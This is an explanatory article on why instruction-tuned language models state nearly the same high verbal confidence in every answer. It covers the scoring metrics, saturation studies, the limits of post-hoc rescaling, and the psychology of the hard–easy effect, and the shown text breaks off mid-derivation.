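# Why instruction-tuned language models state nearly the same high confidence in every answer

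## How a model states its confidence and how the statement is scored

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will usually give a number when a user asks how likely its answer is to be correct. Suppose a user asks what Henry Feilden, a politician, did for a living, and the model answers that he was an architect. When the user asks how sure it is, the model writes "95%". *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) gives this question and wrong answer as an example. The 95% is invented but typical.

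Answers given at 95% confidence should be wrong one time in twenty, so one wrong answer at that level is not a fault. But many models state nearly the same confidence, near the top of the scale, whether their answers are right or wrong. Researchers call this saturation. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, found that seven small models stated at least 95% confidence on an average of 91.7% of trivia questions. The main suspected causes are the training that steers models toward responses people prefer, the text they learn from, and their size. We also need to know what would lower the stated confidence when it should be lower, and whether saturation is the same phenomenon as overconfidence in people, since psychologists have studied when that occurs and how large it is.

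### Where the number comes from

A language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a number. At every position, the model's output layer gives a score to each token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The program then picks one token, either the most probable (greedy decoding) or a random draw weighted by the probabilities. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process to pick the next one.

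The confidence figure comes about in the same way. Cacioli's instruction was simply "After your answer, state your confidence as a percentage from 0 to 100." The model writes its answer, then perhaps the word "Confidence", and then a token for the number. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, write out this last step. If $f_i$ is the score of the number $i$ at that position, then among the numbers from 0 to 100 the model writes $i$ with probability

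$$q_i = \frac{\exp(f_i)}{\sum_{j=0}^{100} \exp(f_j)}.$$

If $q_{95}$ is 0.9, the model will write "95" nine times in ten. The 0.9 is the probability that the model writes that number, while a reader takes the 95% as the probability that the answer is right. The model generates the 95% as text, and nothing in the procedure forces it to match any other quantity in the model. Papers often call it "verbal" or "verbalized" confidence, but "stated confidence" is plainer.

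Token probability is something else: the probability that the output layer assigned to the answer itself. A researcher with access to the output layer can read it off without asking the model anything about confidence. For an answer of $T$ tokens, it is the product

$$P_{\text{answer}} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_T,$$

in which $p_1$ is the probability of the first token given the question, $p_2$ that of the second given the question and the first token, and so on. Longer answers multiply more factors and so come out lower, which is why researchers often take the $T$-th root. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 has a product of 0.36 and a root of 0.6.

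There are good reasons not to treat token probability as the model's "real" confidence and the stated number as a bad copy of it. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, pointed out that token probability measures uncertainty over wordings. A model might divide its probability among "politician", "Member of Parliament" and "statesman", so that each gets a low probability even though nearly all of the total supports the same claim. Token probability also depends heavily on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took fixed answers from five models on four sets of questions and measured their length-adjusted token probability in different contexts. It averaged 0.149 when the answer followed the question alone, and 0.732 when the same answer followed the prompt that had produced it.

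In a related technique, the researcher shows the model a proposed answer and reads the probability it assigns to the token "True". This is closer to a judgment of correctness, but it is still a token probability read from the model rather than part of the text it writes, which is all that ordinary users see. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse, so a result about one is not evidence about the other.

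Researchers can measure agreement across repeated samples without a stated number or access to the output layer. They ask the same question several times with random sampling switched on and count how often the answers match. This measures consistency, and a model can consistently give the same wrong answer. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, took 100 trivia questions and compared each model's answer with three further samples. All three samples agreed with four of one model's nine wrong answers and two of another model's eight.

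### The stages of training

Developers first train a network to predict text. The training procedure runs the network over a very large body of text, compares its predicted probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts the network to make that token more probable. The resulting base model continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Many base models also don't give a confidence figure when asked for one. When Kim and Kang requested confidence figures, they could use only 12% of the replies from one base model, but 97% from another.

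In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the base model on example prompts paired with good responses, written by people or by other models, using much the same next-token objective. The model then answers questions the way the examples do. If the examples contain statements of confidence, the model learns to produce similar ones, whether or not they match its own error rate.

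In preference training, raters see two responses to a prompt and choose the one they prefer. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs of responses, without a separate reward model. Both methods train the model to produce responses that raters prefer, and a rater may not know whether a given answer is correct.

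Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning on tasks that can be checked automatically, such as solving mathematics problems with known results or writing programs that must pass tests. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, get much of their skill from this stage. When the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the model gets no reward for stating its confidence accurately unless the designers add a term for it.

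Developers vary and mix these stages. "Instruction-tuned" covers any model that has had SFT, usually followed by preference training or other reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues observe that current models get no explicit training in stating calibrated confidence, so the confidence they state is largely a by-product of other training.

Researchers began asking language models to state their confidence before chatbots were common. In 2022, Lin and colleagues had to train OpenAI's GPT-3 to do this. They fine-tuned it on about 10,000 arithmetic problems, each followed by GPT-3's own answer and a confidence label equal to its success rate on that type of problem. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) simply prompted models that had been through RLHF to give their best guess and the probability that it was correct. The stated probabilities were better calibrated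 than those estimated by sampling, but this is a narrower result than it sounds because of how the scores are calculated.

### Scoring the number

Every score uses, for each answer, the stated confidence $c_i$, written as a fraction between 0 and 1, and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For example, a model might answer ten questions, get eight right, and write 95% after every answer.

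Overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy:

$$\text{overconfidence} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i.$$

Here it is 0.95 − 0.80, or 15 percentage points. A negative value would mean underconfidence.

Calibration is a stricter demand. It requires that of all the answers given 80%, 80% are right, and likewise at every other level. Expected calibration error (ECE) estimates how far a model falls short. It sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, commonly ten bins of equal width, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin counting in proportion to its size:

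$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|.$$

All ten answers fall into the top bin, so the ECE is that bin's gap between confidence and accuracy, 0.15. When answers fall into several bins, taking the absolute value of each bin's gap keeps overconfidence in one bin from cancelling underconfidence in another.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

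$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2.$$

At a stated confidence of 0.95, each right answer contributes $0.05^2 = 0.0025$ and each wrong one $0.95^2 = 0.9025$. Eight right answers and two wrong ones add up to 1.825, and dividing by ten gives a Brier score of 0.1825, where lower is better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a speaker gets the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

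AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) ignores the level of the numbers and looks only at their order. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c^{+} = c^{-}).$$

Eight right and two wrong answers make sixteen pairs of one right and one wrong answer. All sixteen pairs are tied on confidence, so the AUROC is 0.5, the value when confidence gives no information about which answers are right.

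If the model writes 80% every time, its overconfidence disappears, its ECE falls to 0 and its Brier score improves to 0.16, but its AUROC does not change. By contrast, another model with the same eight right and two wrong answers might write 99% after the right ones and 90% after the wrong ones.

| Stated confidence | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% for every answer | 15 points | 0.15 | 0.1825 | 0.5 |
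| 80% for every answer | 0 points | 0 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| 99% if right, 90% if wrong | 17.2 points | 0.172 | 0.1621 | 1.0 |

The model in the bottom row is the most overconfident of the three but also the most useful, because a reader who learns its pattern can find both errors by looking for answers marked 90%. The model that always writes 80% is perfectly calibrated on these ten answers but doesn't help the reader find the errors. Tian and colleagues knew of this weakness in ECE, which gives a perfect score to a model that is right half the time and always reports 50%.

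Stated confidence can be too high, and it can also fail to vary with correctness, which is a separate fault called a failure of discrimination. The constant 95% has both faults. Anyone who knows the model's accuracy can correct the level by subtracting 15 points, but no formula can correct the lack of variation, because every formula applied to a constant returns a constant. As Cacioli argues, rescaling cannot recover information that the model never put into its output.

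The Brier score shows how much each fault costs. If a model with accuracy $a$ always states the same confidence $c$, its score simplifies to

$$\text{Brier} = (c - a)^2 + a(1 - a).$$

With $a = 0.8$ and $c = 0.95$, the terms are 0.0225 and 0.16. Setting $c$ equal to $a$ removes only the 0.0225. The 0.16 remains until the stated confidence differs between right and wrong answers. A constant confidence near the accuracy is therefore hard to beat, and Lin and colleagues used one as a baseline. After training on addition and subtraction, their GPT-3 scored 0.220 on a test of questions with several correct answers, much better than the constant's 0.341 (lower is better). On multiplication and division it scored 0.155, and the constant scored 0.153.

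AUROC can be misleading when confidence is nearly constant. If the model that always writes 95% instead writes 90% on one of its two wrong answers, eight of the sixteen pairs are no longer ties and AUROC rises from 0.5 to 0.75, even though nine of the ten answers still have the same confidence. A model can therefore have a respectable AUROC while stating its highest confidence almost every time, so AUROC needs to be read alongside the share of answers at that level.

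All of these scores also depend on how answers are graded. When Kim and Kang switched from a lenient matching rule to an exact match, average accuracy fell from 49.3% to 38.7%. The models' stated confidence was the same under both rules, so the switch alone added more than ten points of overconfidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that models from six leading companies state the same confidence whether they are right or wrong, but that several of the paper's conclusions are sensitive to the grading program.

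Real models can come close to the constant 95%. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) describes a language model that runs on users' devices and whose stated confidence on factual questions averaged 98.8%, with an AUROC of 0.471, slightly worse than chance. The paper treats the model's large ECE as partly mechanical, and the ten-answer example shows why. When confidence hardly moves, ECE is roughly that fixed number minus the accuracy, so harder questions raise it even if the model reports confidence in the same way. Meyer and colleagues found the opposite case in two models. After they corrected for errors in the benchmark, stated confidence reached AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement across samples. Those figures rest on only eight or nine wrong answers per model, but they suggest that stated confidence need not be nearly constant.

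## How high and how flat stated confidence is

The average of 91.7% for seven small models comes from a study that Cacioli designed to measure saturation. Before collecting any data, Cacioli publicly registered two predictions. The first was that the models would state at least 95% confidence on more than 60% of questions on average, and the second was that at least four of the seven would fail a check of whether their confidence carried any usable information. The models, which had 3 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), included members of the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families and one small reasoning model from DeepSeek. Each was asked the same 524 short-answer trivia questions from TriviaQA, with the one-sentence request for a percentage quoted earlier. Decoding was greedy, so each model gave one fixed response to each question.

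Both predictions held easily. The seven models stated a confidence of 95% or above in 72.4% to 96.8% of their responses, and for six of them the share was above 87%. The models answered only 59–76% of the questions correctly. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B never stated a confidence below 50% across more than 500 responses.

AUROC lay between 0.527 and 0.683, so right answers tended to get slightly higher stated confidence than wrong ones. But in most of the models this ranking depends on the 3–13% of responses below the ceiling, much as a single lower number raised AUROC in the ten-answer example.

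### The validity screen

Cacioli's check comes from clinical personality testing. Someone who answers "true" to every statement in a questionnaire still gets a score, but the score reflects a habit of answering rather than their personality. Psychologists therefore look for such habits before interpreting scores. To do the same for a language model, Cacioli sorted its answers into four cells by whether the answer was right and whether the stated confidence was at least 50%. The check then runs in a fixed order.

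1. If the model uses fewer than three different confidence values, or more than 95% of its answers fall on the same side of 50%, its confidence is "Invalid" and the screening stops.
2. If any of the four cells holds fewer than five answers, there is too little data for a verdict.
3. The share of answers on the more common side of 50% goes into the record, as a warning only.
4. If at least half of the right answers have low confidence, the verdict is Invalid.
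5. If at least 95% of the wrong answers have high confidence, the verdict is Invalid. Cacioli calls this share $L$.
6. If low confidence is more common among right answers than among wrong ones, confidence points the wrong way, and the verdict is again Invalid.

Steps 4 to 6 also require a statistical margin, so that a model that lands just past a threshold by chance counts as "Indeterminate". None of the seven models reached these steps, because all failed at step 1. Even for the five that sometimes went below 50%, $L$ was between 0.949 and 0.986.

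Cacioli calls this a validity failure rather than a calibration failure, because calibration assumes that stated confidence rises and falls with correctness.

Averaged over the models, stated confidence still followed the difficulty of the question, with a rank correlation of 0.50. Cacioli reads this as a sign that the models have information that is lost when they write the number. But the averages are made from those numbers, so some of the information must remain in them, in differences too small to be much use from any single model. The DeepSeek model also stated lower confidence after longer working, even after Cacioli controlled for the difficulty of the question.

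The April study cited a validation of the screen in which models that failed had a mean AUROC of 0.357, against 0.624 for models that passed. *Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026) withdrew that result in November. The screen and the AUROC had been calculated from the same answers, so they were almost certain to agree, and the most extreme failure came from 71 refusals that the software had logged as confident errors. The new version of the screen no longer fails a model just because nearly all its answers fall on one side of the cut point, since a very accurate model should be confident most of the time. It also requires evidence that confidence tracks correctness, and it reports the cut point with every verdict.

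The result depends heavily on the cut point. Cacioli applied the new version to 33 models, including the leading commercial ones. When the line between high and low confidence was set at 50%, 24 failed. When it was set at 90% or 95%, where the models divide their answers, 28 or 29 passed. The April verdict therefore shows that a 50% threshold is useless for those seven models, but not whether a 95% threshold would work. Most of the seven would probably fail the new version at 50% too, because the limit for $L$ is still 0.95. Passing at 95% doesn't show that a model's confidence is informative, though, since Gemma 3 12B passed with an AUROC of 0.505, which is close to chance. The ceiling rates and AUROCs from the April study are better evidence because they don't depend on the screen.

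These results come from only one numeric prompt, one set of trivia questions, and small quantized models, whose parameters are stored at lower precision to save memory. A scale of ten verbal categories failed differently, by disrupting the answers themselves. Cacioli's program also could not extract a usable response for 18.8% of right answers and 10.1% of wrong ones, so right answers are underrepresented in the scored responses. This hardly affects the ceiling, since the average rose only from 91.7% to 92.7% when Cacioli counted the missing responses as if they had not varied either.

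Missing confidence values can distort results even more. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026), the program that read the responses inserted a confidence of 50 whenever it found none, which happened in 980 of the 1,500 responses from OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B. The paper's first version reported an AUROC of 0.530 for that model and called its confidence anomalous. Without the inserted values, the AUROC was 0.800.

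### Other models and other questions

Stated confidence clusters at high values in mathematics as well as trivia. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, tested three newer models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B, before training them in calibration. They sampled ten responses per question on a large set of mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and the stated values clustered on a few high numbers for both right and wrong answers. The clustering therefore persists despite random sampling and the long reasoning these models write before they answer.

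Wang and colleagues also scored the unmodified Qwen3-8B on sixteen benchmarks. On two of them, its ECE differed widely but its discrimination, measured by AUROC, was almost the same. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model got 94.4% right, with an ECE of 0.034 and an AUROC of 0.679. On WebQuestions, which tests factual knowledge, it got 21.9% right, with an ECE of 0.718 and an AUROC of 0.671. The ECE was higher on WebQuestions because accuracy was more than 70 points lower while stated confidence stayed high.

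In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), 13,121 of 15,000 responses to a prompt with a 0–100 scale gave a confidence of 90 or higher. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that mean stated confidence in five models was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above the mean token probability for the same answers.

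Results are more mixed for the 33 models in Cacioli's atlas, which were tested on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The median model stated 90% confidence or more on 91% of the questions. For some models that was largely justified, because the best ones got about 95% of the questions right. AUROC ranged from 0.498 to 0.806, with a mean of 0.697. Gemma 3 1B had the lowest AUROC and stated a confidence of exactly 100 on 96% of questions. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest, and gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one about four times in five.

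A model's overall AUROC can also hide differences between subjects. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an overall AUROC of 0.712, but 0.889 on applied and professional questions and 0.485 on natural science. Cacioli warns that a single model's profile across subjects is mostly unreliable, because accurate models make few errors in any one subject. But this gap is larger than sampling error would explain.

### What rescaling can and cannot repair

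A developer can correct a model's overconfidence afterwards by collecting questions with known answers, comparing the stated confidence with the accuracy, and fitting a function $g$ that turns each stated number $c$ into a corrected one, $g(c)$. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) proved what such functions can achieve and tested them on eleven instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and TruthfulQA, in which common misconceptions point toward wrong answers. The median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 in all 22 combinations of model and question set.

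Suppose that $g$ is strictly increasing, so that a higher stated number always becomes a higher corrected number. Then

$$c_i > c_j \quad \text{exactly when} \quad g(c_i) > g(c_j).$$

AUROC depends only on how the answers rank by confidence, so the correction does not change it. Accepting the answers with $g(c) \ge \tau$ means accepting those with a stated confidence above some corresponding value on the old scale, so any group of answers that a threshold can select after the correction could already be selected before it, with the same errors. The correction is useful because it changes what the numbers mean, but it does not help to find the wrong answers.

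Some corrections cannot even fix the level. Temperature scaling, a standard method, has a single adjustable number $T$, which must be positive and has nothing to do with the randomness of sampling:

$$\hat{c} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{logit}(c)}{T}\right), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(c) = \log\frac{c}{1-c}, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logit of 0.95 is 2.94. Dividing it by $T = 2$ and converting back gives a corrected confidence of 0.81. With $T = 10$ the result is 0.57, and with $T = 100$ it is 0.507. The result stays above one half for any positive $T$, because the logit of any confidence above one half is positive and remains positive when divided by $T$.

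Now take a model that always states more than one half but has an accuracy $a$ below one half. Its average corrected confidence is still above one half whatever the value of $T$. ECE averages the absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy, and that average cannot be smaller than the overall gap. So

$$\text{ECE} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat{c}_i - a \;>\; \tfrac{1}{2} - a.$$

The smallest Qwen2.5 model got 22.4% of the TruthfulQA questions right, which puts its ECE above 0.276 at any temperature. Shen measured 0.283. In eight of the 22 combinations, the fitting procedure raised $T$ to 100, the highest value Shen allowed. In five of these, the ECE was within one percentage point of $\tfrac{1}{2} - a$, where $a$ is the model's accuracy, and in the other three it was within about three points.

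Platt scaling removes this limit by adding a constant:

$$\hat{c} = \sigma\bigl(s \cdot \operatorname{logit}(c) + b\bigr).$$

A negative $b$ can bring the result below one half. If a model writes 0.95 every time and is right 22.4% of the time, $s = 1$ and $b = -4.19$ turn every 0.95 into 0.224. This corrects the level, but the corrected number is just the model's accuracy on the developer's test questions, and the stated confidence adds no information to it.

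Shen's measurements show a less extreme version of the same pattern. The slope $s$ was positive in every case, so Platt scaling did not change the ranking, and the AUROC in each row below is the same before and after both corrections.

| Model and questions | Accuracy | ECE as stated | ECE after temperature scaling | ECE after Platt scaling | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, TruthfulQA | 22.4% | 0.631 | 0.283 | 0.060 | 0.477 |
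| Gemma3-1B, ARC | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.262 | 0.030 | 0.516 |
| Llama3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 50.7% | 0.401 | 0.055 | 0.067 | 0.519 |
| Gemma3-12B, ARC | 89.2% | 0.068 | 0.050 | 0.051 | 0.509 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.655 |

Gemma3-12B resembles the hypothetical model in the ten-answer example that always writes 80%. Its ECE on the science questions was low before any correction, but its AUROC was barely above chance.

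Shen also tried isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function instead of a smooth curve. It lowered ECE about as well as Platt scaling, but it gives all confidence levels on the same step the same corrected value. On average it merged 20 different confidence levels into about five, which lost some of the little ranking there was.

The corrections are also specific to the questions used to fit them. The best temperature for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.97 (almost no change) on the science questions and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. A developer who doesn't know what users will ask cannot know which correction to apply.

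### What a user loses

A program can use a model's stated confidence to decide what to do with an answer. It might show answers at or above some confidence threshold and otherwise abstain, or pass the question to a person or a more expensive model. If the model states 95% every time, a threshold at or below 95% lets every answer through and a higher one lets none through, so no threshold separates right answers from wrong ones.

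Real models vary their stated confidence a little, so a threshold catches some errors, but often few. Sánchez looked at the wrong answers that models from the six companies gave when the evidence they needed was buried among other material. A program that handed over every answer with a stated confidence below 50 would have caught only 9% of these errors. Raising the threshold to 80 would have caught 28%, since the models stated 80 or above for the other 72%. These figures depend on the grading program, so they are better treated as approximate.

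Shen tested a stricter kind of threshold, which guarantees with 95% statistical assurance that no more than a chosen share of the accepted answers will be wrong. The procedure searches for this threshold using 200 questions with known answers. With a limit of 20% wrong, it found one for only three of the 22 combinations. With a limit of 10%, it found none, partly because 200 questions are too few to prove such a low error rate.

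Stated confidence contributed little to two of the three successes. Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-7B were right on 91.8% and 87.9% of the science questions, so they met the limit while answering 99.8% and 93.3% of them. The threshold substantially reduced errors only for Qwen2.5-14B on TruthfulQA, where it cut the error rate from 21.5% to 14.2% but required handing over more than half of the questions. Thresholds chosen on one question set also did not transfer to the other. With a threshold meant to keep errors at 20% on the science questions, Llama3.1-8B still answered 95.9% of TruthfulQA and got almost half of those answers wrong.

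People who read the answers also have trouble spotting the errors. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* audited the on-device model that Apple makes available to app developers. In 67.9% of its answers to factual questions, the model was wrong while stating a confidence of at least 80%. A classifier that looked for errors using fifteen features visible to users, including length, hedging words, readability and stated confidence, reached an AUROC of only 0.548. Comparing five sampled answers to the same question worked much better, with an AUROC of 0.749 on trivia and 0.789 on mathematics, but it requires the program to generate several answers each time a user wants one.

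## The hard–easy effect in people and in models

Qwen3-8B was more than 70 points less accurate on factual questions than on school mathematics, but its stated confidence stayed high on both, so most of the lost accuracy turned into overconfidence. Psychologists call a similar pattern in people the hard–easy effect. People are most overconfident on hard tests, less so on easier ones, and often underconfident on the easiest. Anyone who states the same confidence in every answer will also show this effect, so finding it in models does not by itself show that they learned a human bias from human writing. The comparison depends on how strong the effect is and what produces it.

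### What psychologists found

The standard experiment uses questions with two possible answers. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of the early research, gives the example of asking whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur. The participant picks an answer and then states the probability that it is right, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty. The review concluded that people overestimate their knowledge in most tasks, although weather forecasters, who practise giving probabilities every day, were quite well calibrated.

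Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1977) found that people answering general knowledge questions of this kind were overconfident when they got fewer than about 75% right and underconfident when they got more right. *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) later collected 130 sets of results from such experiments. In 95 of them, the researchers had not drawn their questions at random from a defined subject. The line through those 95 results runs from 20 points of overconfidence at 50% accuracy to 17 points of underconfidence at 100%, so mean confidence rose only from about 70% to about 83% while accuracy doubled.

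Many psychologists took overconfidence to be a flaw in how people think. Some suggested that people search their memory for evidence that supports their answer and neglect evidence against it. Plous, in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, wrote that no problem in judgment was "more prevalent and more potentially catastrophic than overconfidence". In the 1990s, critics began to argue that the experiments produced much of this overconfidence.

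### Trick questions and noisy answers

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting argued in 1991 that the choice of questions caused the overconfidence. People often answer with a rule of thumb that is usually right, and their confidence reflects how often the rule works in ordinary life. But quiz writers like surprising facts, so they pick too many questions on which the rule fails. Lichtenstein and colleagues had already warned about such questions in 1976, with the example of whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. Overconfidence almost disappeared on fairer tests, which drew their questions at random from a defined set, such as all German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants.

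Griffin and Tversky replied in 1992 that the city questions were easier. People got 72% of them right, compared with 53% of the general knowledge questions, so the hard–easy effect could explain the whole difference. When Griffin and Tversky asked their own, harder questions about American states, accuracy ranged from 49% to 68% and people were overconfident again.

With 130 results, Juslin and colleagues could separate the two explanations. Mean confidence was 73% on both kinds of test, but accuracy was 64% on the selected questions and 72% on the random ones, so overconfidence was 9 points and 1 point. When they compared hard tests of both kinds, matched at 65% accuracy, overconfidence was 10 points on the selected questions and still 5 on the random ones. Trick questions therefore account for part of the overconfidence, but people were also overconfident on hard questions drawn at random.

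Random error is another possible explanation. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, argued that people whose private judgments are accurate can seem both overconfident and underconfident if their reports contain noise. Suppose a participant guesses at every question on a hard test. The accurate report is 50%, the bottom of the scale, so any error raises it. If half the reports are 50% and half are 60%, mean confidence is 55% and the participant looks 5 points overconfident. On a test where the participant knows every answer, the accurate report is 100%, so errors of the same size can only lower it and produce 5 points of underconfidence. Juslin and colleagues estimated from the scatter in their data that such errors would produce about 6 points of overconfidence at 50% accuracy and about 6 points of underconfidence at 100%.

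The way overconfidence is calculated also adds to the effect. Overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, so a graph of overconfidence against accuracy has accuracy on both axes. If an unlucky choice of questions makes measured accuracy 5 points too low, measured overconfidence is 5 points too high, so the test looks harder than it is and the test-takers look more overconfident than they are. To avoid this, Juslin and colleagues split each data set in two and measured accuracy on one half and overconfidence on the other.

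They applied both corrections to the random-question tests from their own laboratory. Before correction, the slope was −0.63, meaning that overconfidence fell by 6.3 points for every extra 10 points of accuracy. Correcting for the ends of the scale changed the slope to −0.41, and splitting the data changed it to −0.42. With both corrections it was −0.20, which they could not distinguish from zero, though they warned that errors might accumulate when the corrections are combined. They also looked for a study with random questions, accuracy above 75% and significant overconfidence, which would have been good evidence of a real bias, but found none.

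Keren argued in 1997 that enough studies had found overconfidence with carefully randomized questions to rule out a purely statistical explanation. *Should observed overconfidence be dismissed as a statistical artifact?* (2000) was a direct critique of Erev and colleagues. In *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence* (2009), Merkle pointed out that the "random error" in these models can include real biases as well as noise, so a good fit to the data does not show that people are unbiased.

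Merkle also proved that the effect is nearly unavoidable. Take several tests, and let $a$ be the accuracy and $c$ the mean confidence on each. The hard–easy effect means that overconfidence, $c - a$, tends to fall as accuracy rises, so the covariance of the two is negative. That covariance is

$$\operatorname{cov}(a,\,c-a) = \operatorname{cov}(a,c) - \operatorname{var}(a),$$

which is negative exactly when

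$$\operatorname{sd}(c)\,\operatorname{corr}(a,c) < \operatorname{sd}(a).$$

If confidence has nothing to do with the questions, the correlation is zero and the condition always holds. Merkle gives the example of an undergraduate who rushes through a 45-minute experiment in three minutes. But perfectly calibrated people meet the condition too. Someone who is 70% sure of every answer, and has a 70% chance of being right each time, might get eight out of ten on one test and six out of ten on the next. By luck, that person looks 10 points underconfident on the first test and 10 points overconfident on the second. The presence of the effect therefore doesn't show whether someone is well calibrated. A useful comparison has to measure difficulty independently of the participants' own scores, and consider the strength of the effect as well as its direction.

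### A speaker who never changes the number

A model that always states 95% confidence shows the full hard–easy effect. If it gets 60% of a hard test right, it is 35 points overconfident, and if it gets 98% of an easy test right, it is 3 points underconfident. Each point of accuracy it gains reduces its overconfidence by one point, so the slope of overconfidence against accuracy is −1.

People shift from overconfidence to underconfidence when their accuracy rises past about 75%, the middle of a scale that runs from 50% to 100%. A model that always states the same confidence shifts when its accuracy passes that stated number. If it always states 95%, it looks overconfident on almost every test and can be underconfident only on tests where it answers more than 95% of the questions correctly.

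Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, looked for the effect in eleven models from 2024 and 2025, in a study whose plan they registered in advance. Five were reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4. The other six were ordinary chat models: DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3, and the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1. There were six sets of questions:

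- true-or-false trivia
- multiple-choice science questions
- logic puzzles from the American law school admission test
- reading questions from the SAT, a college admission test
- ready-made answers, about half of them false, for which the model only had to state its confidence
- LifeEval, a new test about life expectancy

Most of the prompts asked for some reasoning before the answer and for a probability that honestly reflected how likely the answer was to be right. On multiple-choice questions, the models gave a probability for every option. Overall, they stated 88% confidence in their preferred answers and got 79% right. This nine-point gap depends on the mix of questions, because most models were underconfident on the science and reading questions, which they found easy, and many were very overconfident on the logic puzzles.

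Some models behaved almost exactly like the constant speaker. Claude Haiku 3 got 29.1% of the logic puzzles and 88.4% of the reading questions right, but its mean stated confidence was 67.4% on the puzzles and 67.5% on the reading questions. It was therefore 38 points overconfident on the puzzles and 21 points underconfident on the reading questions. Llama 3.1 8B stated slightly more confidence on the puzzles (88.8%) than on the reading questions (85.5%), although it got only 33.7% of the puzzles and 83.8% of the reading questions right.

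### Difficulty that the model can see

Logic puzzles and reading questions differ in many ways besides difficulty. Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary difficulty and keep everything else the same. A typical question says that an American man has lived to at least 25 and asks the model to guess his age at death, then to state how likely the guess is to be within 5 years of the truth. Other versions change the sex, the minimum age, and the margin, which can be 1, 5, 10 or 20 years.

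The right confidence follows from the life tables that the US Social Security Administration publishes. Let $q_i$ be the chance that a person who reaches age $i$ dies at that age, and $S_i$ the chance that the person in the question lives to age $i$. For a guess $k$ and a margin of $r$ years, the true probability of success is

$$P(k,r) = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\, q_i .$$

The best guess is the age that makes this sum largest. Michael and colleagues define the difficulty $h$ of a question as 1 minus the probability that this guess succeeds. Difficulty is therefore calculated from the tables and doesn't depend on how well any model did, which avoids putting accuracy on both axes.

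With a margin of 1 year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but their guesses had a 9.6% chance of being close enough. With a margin of 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. Stated confidence rose by 46 percentage points while the true probability rose by 82, so the models adjusted a little more than half as much as they should have.

To measure this for each model, Michael and colleagues fitted a line to overconfidence against difficulty and reported its slope, the hard–easy coefficient. A model that always picks the best age succeeds with probability $1 - h$. Suppose that its stated confidence is $c_0 - s h$, so that $s$ is the share of each change in difficulty that reaches the stated number. Then

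$$\text{overconfidence} = (c_0 - s h) - (1 - h) = (c_0 - 1) + (1 - s)\,h .$$

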